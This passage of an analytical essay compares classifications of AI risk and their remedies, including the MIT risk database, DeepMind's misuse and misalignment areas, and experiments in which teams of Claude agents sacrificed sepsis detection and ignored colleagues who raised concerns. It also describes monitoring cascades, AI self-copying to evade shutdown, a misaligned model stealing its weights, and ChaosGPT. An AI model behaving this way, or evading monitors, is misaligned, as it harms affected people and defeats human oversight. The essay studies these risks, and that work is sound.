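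Critch and Russell propose remedies for each type. For diffusion of responsibility, they want regulators to classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs, and an institution to watch how algorithms interact worldwide. For impacts that are bigger than expected, they suggest systems that account for how many copies are running, because advice to have lunch in Central Park is harmless when given to one person but not when given to a million. For willful indifference, they recommend outside audits and AI systems that auditors can understand. The suggestions are sensible, but they come from thinking through the stories. Several, like the hospital's pump limit, would help with more than one type.

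### What the yes/no questions guarantee

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and divide its possible causes until they have covered them all. Every harm gets a yes or a no to the first question, those with a yes go on to the next, and so on. The five questions therefore sort every harm into one of six types. The types do not overlap, provided that each question has one right answer.

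The question about a unified group has to come first, because the others are about what the creators expected or intended. If many companies built the systems with different aims, there may be no common intention. Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's eight pathways for assuming that there always is one. They describe diffusion of responsibility as a "hedge" in case their other types leave something out. It therefore serves partly as an "other" category, and may group cases that share little except the lack of a single creator.

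A scheme can cover everything and still be useless, as the single category "harm involving AI" is. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

People using the method may also give different answers, because "major impact" and "substantial risk" have no thresholds, and a company's engineers may expect something that its directors do not. Even Critch and Russell's own examples are open to dispute. In one, scientists release a free program that predicts who will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then steal to get by, and police use it to choose suspects. Critch and Russell classify this as diffusion of responsibility, but one team of scientists created the program, so "bigger than expected" fits at least as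 well.

The decision tree has a more serious problem with criminal weaponization. In one of Critch and Russell's examples, somebody adapts delivery-drone software so that the drones carry explosives. The company that created the software meant no harm, so a strict reading of the tree's questions would put the case under a type for unexpected results. It counts as criminal only if the person who adapted the software is also a creator. The difference between that person and the company matters, as it does between the janitor and the army in Yampolskiy's cell a, because only an honest company would take Critch and Russell's advice to make its software harder to alter.

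Critch later wrote a narrower tree with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for events in which AI is involved in killing all or almost all humans (*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They first ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The earlier tree would classify an AI that turned on its well-meaning creators as "worse than expected", the same type as the email helper.

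When an event fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest one on their list. This keeps the categories separate, but if a state and its AI both intended to kill, the event would count as the state's doing only because states come first. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately offer no solutions, arguing that any means of preventing such an event gives somebody the power to prevent it, and that who should hold this power is a political question outside the scope of their paper.

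### Testing remedies on teams of AI agents

Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Something similar happens in teams of AI agents, and researchers can test remedies on these teams far more easily than on an industry.

An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. The researchers mainly blamed the way teams divide work. Agents with a narrow job tended to lose sight of ethical limits, and some ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped emailing them. The researchers mentioned diffusion of responsibility only briefly.

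Several of the same researchers then looked for the mechanism and a fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another directly. The researchers tested five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

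One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which alone cost an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients.

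With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' software did, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In the other programming task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on another.

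Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the teams. They added a group chat. They had agents review one another's work, in several arrangements, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, or told them all to report concerns to the manager. They had the manager appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. They also had the manager write a safety requirements document before dividing up the work.

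The table gives the average improvement over an unmodified team, in percentage points, for the arrangements the researchers analysed most closely. Safety here means the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
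| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead more than closed the average gap between teams and single agents. Group chat helped some models, but its average effect was not statistically significant. Neither the reviews nor telling every programmer to take responsibility closed the gap. On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference on average. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable choice across both tasks, but the news teams still fell short of the single agents. On a set of business-proposal writing tasks, an independent ethics lead raised teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's ethics score.

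The success of the safety lead suggested diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, so in this case a remedy pointed to the cause. To check, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Once the researchers allowed for the three behaviours statistically, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24.1 points to 3.9:

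(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

On the news task, the same calculation gave only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The 84% is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random, so they can say the safety lead caused the improvement, but they only observed the three behaviours, which might partly reflect something else.

Even if the diagnosis is right for the sepsis task and nobody had taken charge of safety, several remedies fit, including making everyone responsible, making one agent responsible and sending all concerns to the manager. The researchers had to try these to find out that appointing one agent worked best. The safety document also helped, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the system or noticed harm. The researchers infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Someone who looked only for remedies for diffused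 responsibility could easily have missed this one.

The researchers tested only Claude, so the results may not apply to other companies' models. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tested. The researchers who tested Claude also used the single agent's choice between lives and money as the standard, which is a value judgement. The safety lead and document together went beyond that standard on the sepsis task, which would usually mean treating more patients at a higher cost.

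The experiment does not directly test the type that Critch and Russell call diffusion of responsibility, which concerns the human creators of AI. If a hospital used one of these teams and patients died, investigators could still hold a particular company or hospital accountable for building the software, so the case would probably count as "worse than expected". The remedy may not carry over either. A manager can appoint a safety lead with a single instruction, but nobody in the story of the automated companies has the authority to appoint one for the whole economy.

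## The MIT database: 1,725 risks sorted by actor, intent and timing

Slattery and colleagues at MIT collected risks that other people had already described, tried to sort them, and changed the categories when the descriptions did not fit. Critch and Russell had instead written their questions first and then told stories to illustrate the answers. The first version of the MIT database, from August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

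### Collecting the risks

In April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that propose a classification of AI risks. Two reviewers read the titles and abstracts using software that learns from a reader's early choices and moves the most promising papers up the list. Because of a fault, the software placed one of four papers the team already knew were important several thousand places down. When the reviewers switched to a different model, the paper appeared among the first two.

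The team then followed citations in both directions and asked experts what was missing. It later added 31 documents, 22 by March 2025 and another nine by December 2025, based on recommendations rather than a new search.

The team left out documents about a single industry, place or type of risk, and documents that discuss sources of risk only in very general terms. It added the second rule after registering its study plan. The database therefore omits some writing about the causes of AI risk, but it includes Yampolskiy's matrix, Critch and Russell's decision tree, and the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues.

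Five people extracted the risks, keeping as close as they could to the original wording, so the database contains repetitions. For example, three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, list some nearly identical risks, and each paper's risks count separately. A document that divides fraud into ten kinds can also add ten entries instead of one.

### Three rounds of changes to Yampolskiy's matrix

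Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers sort their material with an existing classification and revise it wherever the material does not fit. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but the starting classification influences everything that follows. The team chose Yampolskiy's matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited, and because its categories were defined well enough to use.

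The team had to separate two questions that Yampolskiy's columns combined, because "on purpose" and "by mistake" describe an intention, whereas "independently" describes who or what is acting. They asked whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system, and whether anyone intended the result. For example, Yampolskiy's cell a became external, intentional and pre-deployment. Cells g and h, in which a system changes itself, became internal and unintentional.

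In the first round, three people sorted a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad a term, because intention and timing also seemed to be part of it. They had mostly been recording who acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They also wanted to separate unclear descriptions from those that clearly named something other than a person or an AI system, since one document mentioned aliens. Finally, they moved "environmental" from the question about intention to the question about the actor, because they had used it only when nobody was acting.

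In the second round, two people sorted more risks and found that two answers to each question covered most of the clearly described ones. They put everything else under a third answer, "Other". This simplified the scheme, but it again grouped risks from aliens with the unclear cases.

Four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme in the third round. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, since people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor, so the team changed the word to "entity". Even with the new label, a coder still has to decide whether a chatbot that gives a wrong dose made a decision or was a faulty tool someone else was using. Another expert suggested recording severity and probability, which matter greatly for policy, but the team left this for future work.

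### The three questions

The final version, the Causal Taxonomy, has three questions with three possible answers each:

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, or AI | Something else causes it, or the description is unclear |
| Intent: is the risk an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional (expected), or unintentional (unexpected) | The description does not make this clear |
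| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Pre-deployment, or post-deployment | The description gives no clear time |

This makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A risk also goes under "Other" if both main answers to a question apply. For instance, generative AI uses electricity and cooling water in both training and use, so the timing of this risk is "Other". This rule makes the answers mutually exclusive, but it groups risks that occur at both stages with risks whose timing nobody stated. A regulator would want to treat these differently, since the first kind may need attention at both stages, while the second needs a better description first.

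Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues counted a system as deployed once end users first use it. A system that only its developers use is therefore still pre-deployment, however long they have relied on it. A 2026 scheme called ASTRA instead divides timing into development, deployment and usage. That division could separate a hospital's decision to install a chatbot without a second check from a nurse's mistake in using it.

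The MIT scheme has a place for all five candidate sources in the hospital example, including the missing check, which had no obvious cell in Yampolskiy's matrix:

| Candidate source | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated dosing table in the training data | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| Chatbot tuned to sound sure of itself | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
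| Weight typed in pounds | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Drug file altered by an attacker | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| No second check at night | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

The designers chose the confident tone deliberately but did not expect an overdose, so the intent is "unintentional". The nurse's slip and the missing check have the same actor, intent and timing, although the slip might call for a clearer form and the missing check for a pharmacist on the night shift.

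All five answers under "entity" are "human" because the example describes what people did. Someone else might describe the same case only as "the chatbot gives wrong doses". The team sorted each risk as its original writer presented it, without guessing at unstated causes, so this description would probably count as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The answers therefore depend partly on how far back a writer traces the cause.

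The same thing happens with real entries. The database lists AI as the cause in 71% of its entries on unfair discrimination and people in only 13%. Yet the team's own account of this risk begins with the people who program the systems, supply the training data and decide how to process it.

An AI system can also count as acting intentionally. The team classified 51% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals as both "AI" and "intentional". Its first adaptation of Yampolskiy's matrix had treated all such internal causes as unintentional, and Aliman and colleagues would have blamed the designers in most of these cases. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible could reach a different answer under each scheme.

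### What the counts show

The team applied the Causal Taxonomy to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. The table compares the results with those of the first version:

| Answer | August 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34% | 38% |
| AI | 51% | 42% |
| Other entity | 15% | 20% |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Other intent | 27% | 30% |
| Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
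| Other timing | 24% | 25% |

Only eight of the 27 combinations have a main answer to every question. In the 2026 version, their shares are:

| Entity and timing | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Human, pre-deployment | 2% | 3% |
| AI, pre-deployment | under 2% | 2% |
| Human, post-deployment | 18% | 4% |
| AI, post-deployment | 5% | 14% |

Of the eight combinations of actor, intent and timing, the two largest are deliberate human acts after deployment, such as fraud, and unintended AI behaviour after deployment, such as giving false information. The eight together contain about half of the sorted risks. The other half are marked "Other" on at least one of the three factors, which leaves that factor unspecified.

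These percentages are shares of written descriptions. The 18% does not mean that misuse will cause 18% of the harm, or that it is more likely than a malfunction. Deliberate human acts before deployment, which roughly correspond to Yampolskiy's cell a, make up 2% of the entries, or about 30. Yampolskiy thought these were the most important dangers. He could still be right, because a danger that few people write about could do the most damage.

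Post-deployment risks make up a large share of the database, and Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to this stage may hide threats from development itself. They add that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not review. Some of the imbalance may come from asking when a risk occurs, rather than when a system became dangerous, as Yampolskiy did. Most systems cannot do much harm to the public until the public starts using them, so the harms that writers describe usually happen after deployment, even if the cause lies in the training data. Among the entries on unfair discrimination, 61% are post-deployment and 16% pre-deployment. A regulator who used these figures to decide where to act might neglect the training data.

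The shares can shift easily as documents are added. AI's lead over people as the cause of risk fell from 17 percentage points in 2024 to four after the team added 31 documents, so the drop does not show that AI systems had become less dangerous or people more so. If the team kept its answers for the original risks, it attributed only about a third of the added risks to AI, compared with half of the original ones.

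A single document can be very one-sided. All the sorted risks from Marchal and colleagues (2024) are deliberate human acts, while all those from Ghosh and colleagues (2025) come from AI systems. Adding more documents like either one would change the totals again.

### Training for people, standards for machines

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the taxonomy to design targeted interventions. For example, regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements, presumably for people, and risks from AI systems through technical standards. This is only an illustration, but it is where the paper most directly links the source of a danger to a remedy.

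Training suits only some of the human-caused risks. Adding up the relevant combinations, I get about 23 of the 38 percentage points for risks involving people who intended the result. A course on responsible use will not stop a fraudster and might even help one commit fraud. About nine points involve people who did not expect the result. Training is more promising for them, but it still may not be the best remedy. The hospital could teach its nurses to convert pounds to kilograms, but it could also have the chatbot ask for the unit.

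The advice about technical standards has a similar problem. The database lists AI as the cause of 87% of its entries on false or misleading information. A standard might help by requiring a medical chatbot to take its doses from an approved table. But ECRI advises training staff and checking the chatbot's answers, and both measures act on people. Slattery and colleagues give technology managers better advice than simply matching human causes with training and AI causes with standards. They say that many "AI risks" require human intervention in design, development or governance.

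### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Timing is no more reliable as a guide to remedies. In the MIT database, 76% of the risks listed under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm are classified as caused by people, 85% as intentional and 89% as post-deployment. A policymaker who wanted to act at the stage where most of these risks arise might monitor how people use AI models, block suspicious accounts and prosecute hackers.

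The Chinese company Moonshot acted much earlier. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

Moonshot noticed that the model became better at hacking with more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the skill to security-related content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

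The company then measured the effect by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with the software's defences switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

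The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Compared with the progress since Kimi K3, though, the effect was small:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new networks the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. This result shows how much skill remained after the cuts, but finding out how much they removed would require a comparison with the uncut version.

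Moonshot had a good reason to act on the training. As AISI point out, people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for hacking and close the accounts of people who attempt it. Moonshot can do this on its own service, but not on other people's computers. The MIT scheme would assign the same actor, intent and timing to a hacker who uses a private model and one who uses a downloaded model. To choose a remedy, a policymaker also has to know how the developer released the model.

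The hacker's decision and the model's skill both contribute to the same attack. Calling the training data the real source of the danger, and so concluding that Moonshot acted at the source, means choosing the earlier of these two causes. The MIT database is compatible with that choice, because it lists dangerous capabilities separately from cyberattacks. AI is the stated cause in 90% of the dangerous-capability entries, and only 45% of them are post-deployment. The choice is tempting here because the training data are where the company found something it could change.

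The people who maintain Linux can also repair the flaw, which would stop the attack whether the hacker used Kimi, another model or no AI at all. A policymaker's choice between these measures depends on what each one costs, how well it works and who can carry it out.

Moonshot's remedy also has drawbacks for defenders. The company argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a model that is worse at hacking may also be less useful for this work.

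Moonshot's competitors limit what the company can achieve alone. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a hacker who wanted a more skilled open model than Kimi could download that one. Moonshot said it did not want open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a reasonable aim for one company, but reducing the hacking ability available to everyone would take cooperation among several, the kind of collective problem Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

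### How reliable is the sorting?

A single person sorted each risk by entity, intent and timing, and discussed it with the team where necessary. The team had earlier tested agreement on which documents to consider, and two reviewers made the same decision about 21 of 23 articles. That test does not show whether two people would sort the same risk the same way.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users can sort new risks reliably, and they call for a study with outside coders. Such a test matters most where the results are close. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI and 38% to people, so reclassifying about 30 of the 1,480 risks from "AI" to "human" would produce a tie. The gap between post-deployment and pre-deployment risks is much larger, and it would take many more errors to close it.

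The team also says that choosing between people and AI simplifies risks that arise from their interaction. A nurse who trusts a confident chatbot is an example. Entries on such overreliance are split, with 45% attributed to people, 23% to AI and 32% to "Other". The database also does not record how risks affect one another, so it would list the hospital's outdated table and its missing second check as separate, unlinked entries.

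Some uses of the database depend much less on accurate sorting. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use its 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design, and that auditors turn its entries into test scenarios. Regulators interpreting a vague word such as "harm" can look up specific examples. A developer worried about the period before release can start with the 13% of risks assigned to that period, though the "Other" category will contain more such risks. A wrongly sorted entry is seldom a serious problem for these uses, since people can still find it by searching in other ways.

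Researchers can also use the database to find subjects that existing lists often leave out. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI agents interacting, and only 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. This low coverage may or may not mean that the subjects deserve more attention.

The team says that even after the risks are ranked, it will remain unclear how companies and governments should best reduce them without holding back innovation. The team leaves that question to future studies. MIT keeps its list of mitigations in a separate database.

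## Two classifications that attach remedies to each source

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides severe AI dangers into four groups by source and makes suggestions for each. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* goes further and groups dangers by the remedies they would need. Both papers are counterexamples to the view that nobody can work out what to do about a danger from its source.

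### Four causes, with suggestions for each

Hendrycks and colleagues, of the Center for AI Safety, are concerned with events that would devastate vast numbers of people. Each of their sources stands for a different kind of cause:

| Source | Kind of cause | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use: people use AI to do large-scale harm | Intentional | Screen customers before giving them access to dangerous systems; remove biological data from the training of general-purpose models; make developers legally liable |
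| AI race: competition pushes companies and countries to use unsafe AI | Environmental or structural | Safety regulation; international agreements; a joint public project like CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Organizational risks: accidents happen in complex systems and the organisations that build them | Accidental | Hire outsiders to look for hazards; appoint a chief risk officer; release systems in stages |
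| Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are | Internal | Keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be very costly; build an international off-switch; fund research into making models honest |

The kinds of cause have almost the same names as Yampolskiy's columns, but "environment" now covers competition, which laws and treaties can affect, instead of cosmic rays and signals from extraterrestrials, which governments can do very little about. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose sources that "warrant intervention", which makes their list more practical.

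The categories also help to rule out some remedies. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people because they wanted to bring about the end of the world. A chief risk officer would not have changed their minds. Screening customers would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after errors of judgement at NASA. The space race had largely ended by then, so a treaty to slow it would probably not have helped either.

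### Grouping dangers by what would help

The DeepMind researchers, led by Rohin Shah, say they wanted to find "pathways to harm that can be addressed through similar mitigation strategies". They consider only harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which excludes a single car crash, for example. They group these harms by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because defending against a hostile person takes different methods than defending against a hostile AI system.

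| Area | Who intends or knows of the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intends it, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack vital infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes it, against the developer's wishes | An AI system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system does not know that it will cause harm the developer did not intend | An AI system overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance |
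| Structural risks | Nobody intends it, and no single person or system is at fault | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

"Know" has a very broad meaning here. An AI system counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, where researchers could in principle find it. A lending model that gives lower scores to applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, even if it cannot report its own bias. A chatbot makes a mistake if it tells a joke about death to someone it doesn't know is at a funeral.

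*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* focuses on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, the company first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If so, it tries to keep that ability from people who would abuse it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious behaviour, reserve some abilities for vetted customers and protect the model's weights from theft. It also hopes to use AI to fix weaknesses in vital infrastructure before attackers find them. A team then tries to break the safeguards, and is given extra advantages because a real attacker might put in more effort.

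The plan for misalignment has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. This requires accurate feedback, which people cannot easily give on work they do not understand. One proposal is to have two copies of the model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case the training fails, developers also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they did not trust.

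The researchers set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. They recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions automatically before they take effect, and releasing them in stages. They allow for exceptions, such as armies that use AI despite the danger because they fear falling behind.

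They set structural risks aside because these often need new institutions or social norms, which a single developer cannot create. They add that each structural risk often needs its own approach. If so, structural risks do not have similar remedies, although similar remedies were supposed to be the reason for grouping dangers this way. These risks instead share the need for somebody other than the developer to do most of the work.

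The scheme works better for loss of control, which the first International AI Safety Report treats as one subject. The DeepMind researchers split it into three. They class deliberately setting an AI system loose as misuse, because they expect the right defences to resemble those against a terrorist who uses AI to develop a weapon. If a system escapes control against everyone's wishes, they class it as misalignment. If people gradually come to depend on AI until they can no longer take charge, they class the risk as structural. A government that looked only at the outcome might give all three problems to the same experts.

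Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar choice when they discuss ChaosGPT under malicious use, although it was also an attempt to create a rogue AI. Somebody built this agent using GPT-4, about a month after OpenAI released the model, and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent collected information on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it was not capable enough to do much more.

### The facts behind the remedies

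Even in these schemes, the category alone does not determine the remedy. Suppose a hacker asks two models for help attacking a power grid, and one of them is too weak to help. Both requests are attempted misuse by the same person with the same intention. Under the DeepMind plan, the weak model needs no special safeguards, while the strong one may need all of them, depending on tests of what each model can do.

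The answer can also change over time. In April 2025, the DeepMind researchers wrote that early evidence suggested existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. Eighteen months later, Moonshot thought Kimi K3.1 Pro was so skilled at hacking that the company removed some of the model's training material. Hacking counted as misuse in both years, but the models had become much better at it.

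Blocking access to a model also works only if the company controls it, and Moonshot no longer controls Kimi once people have downloaded it. The DeepMind researchers say their plan depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in models from a few central developers. If these abilities instead came from combining several easily copied components, an attacker could rebuild one without its safeguards. The researchers would also like to remove dangerous abilities altogether, but they say this is technically hard to achieve and could harm legitimate uses. Moonshot's experience is consistent with that difficulty, since Kimi kept most of its hacking skill after the cuts.

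A further assumption is that the developer means well. The DeepMind definitions of misuse and misalignment cover only harm that the developer does not want, so they exclude a government that builds an AI weapon for itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that designers are especially well placed to misuse AI because changing its behaviour is their job, and that a dictator could force them to misuse it. Vetting customers does not prevent harm by the company itself.

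Yampolskiy's example of the missing minus sign illustrates the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two real cases in which people reversed an AI system's goal. At OpenAI, researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while tidying up code, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. In 2022, another team deliberately changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons.

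A protected copy of the goal would expose Yampolskiy's hacker and could also have caught OpenAI's accident, but it could not catch a team that changes its own system on purpose. The accident and the hack therefore share a remedy even though they belong in different categories. The deliberate change needs a different remedy from the hack, although both are intentional.

Some of the recommendations depend on judgements about quantity that can't be derived from any category. For example, to reduce organisational accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues want at least about 30% of an AI company's research scientists to work on safety. Classifying a danger as an organisational accident doesn't show that 30% is a better figure than 10% or 60%.

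The value of monitoring likewise depends on numbers. Suppose that people send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and that a cheap automatic monitor catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

innocent requests flagged: about 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged requests would be malicious. The DeepMind researchers propose passing suspicious cases on to a more expensive monitor. If that monitor catches 99% of the malicious requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, about 98 malicious and 100 innocent requests remain, few enough for people to read. These figures are invented. If there were one malicious request a day instead of 100, staff would still have to read about 100 innocent requests to find it. Whether that is worth the money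 depends on what the malicious user could do, which again depends on the model's abilities.

### Remedies and harms that cross the categories

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists several remedies under more than one heading. It recommends limiting access to powerful systems in response to malicious use, the AI race and organisational risks. It proposes legal liability for developers whose systems people misuse, and for cloud companies whose computers rogue AIs might run on. Good information security is an organisational matter, but its purpose is to stop thieves. Removing a model's knowledge of how to engineer a virus would hinder both terrorists and rogue AIs.

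The DeepMind plan has similar overlaps. Monitoring defends against both misuse and misalignment. So does protecting the weights, since either a thief or the model itself might try to copy them out of the company. A government that approved a separate programme for each category could easily pay for the same safeguard twice.

Harms can cross the categories too. For example, a criminal might order an AI agent to steal money from a bank, and the agent might then copy itself to other computers so that nobody, including the criminal, can switch it off. The theft is misuse and the copying is misalignment. Blocking the criminal's account might stop the theft but leave the copies running. The DeepMind researchers give the reverse example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They advise using remedies from both areas in such cases, and say future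 work should look for remedies specific to the combination.

Their definitions may overlap even in simpler cases. If a model recognises that a request is part of a cyberattack and helps anyway, the user has misused it, but the model has also knowingly caused harm that its developer did not want, which arguably fits the definition of misalignment. The overlap matters little in practice, because training the model to refuse would address both problems. The researchers say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and should not count as a categorisation. They have given up two of Howard and Longstaff's tests to make the areas more useful.

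A more serious problem is that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Governments might restrict powerful AI to a trusted few to prevent terrorism. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that those few could then use AI for surveillance and propaganda, and might keep power indefinitely. They classify both terrorism and this kind of repression under the same source, malicious use, so governments can't decide how far to restrict access from the category alone. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a balance, which requires comparing the two dangers.

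Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. An AI system that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task may take power from humanity if it pursues goals of its own. If it reliably does what its operators want, they may use it to take power themselves, which would be much harder with a system that nobody can steer.

They then look at how developers currently steer their models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The raters usually reward helpful and honest answers, which makes the model more useful to everybody, including someone who wants to make a weapon. They also reward harmless answers, which makes the model less useful to that person, but users keep finding ways around this part of the training. Anyone who can train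 the model further can undo it cheaply. Designers can use the same methods to give a model whatever goals they like.

Corrigibility, a system's openness to correction, has the same drawback, because people who can correct a system can also redirect it to a bad purpose.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and accept that some alignment methods might not increase the risk of misuse. They think research on making a system's behaviour stable under attack is a promising example, although a stable system with badly chosen goals would be harder to fix. They also place great weight on good governance. Better steering is mostly an advantage if a trustworthy institution controls the system, but it could be disastrous if the institution is corrupt. A policymaker therefore has to judge the institution as well as the method, and labelling a danger "misuse" or "misalignment"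 does not settle that judgement.

Safety work can also backfire within a single company. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training a model to please its users makes it less likely to produce abusive language, but also better at reasoning and planning, because users prefer capable assistants. A company that measured only abusive language would record an improvement while the model became more dangerous in other ways. They recommend measuring safety and general ability together to see whether a remedy has reduced the overall risk.

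### Dividing up the work

Categories designed around remedies are most useful for deciding who should work on a problem. Computer security specialists know how to protect a model from thieves, alignment researchers know how to look for hidden goals, and diplomats know how to negotiate a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rogue AIs require a greater share of technical work than the other three sources in their classification. A government could reasonably use that to decide which experts to hire. It would still need to test whether the experts' solutions worked and estimate their costs before deciding which to pay for. The DeepMind researchers call for careful cost-benefit analysis wherever safeguards would limit the benefits of AI.

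These groups depend on the available remedies, so their boundaries may move as the remedies change. Google DeepMind puts its plan for misuse into practice through its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version set separate thresholds and a separate approach to mitigation for misuse, misalignment and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

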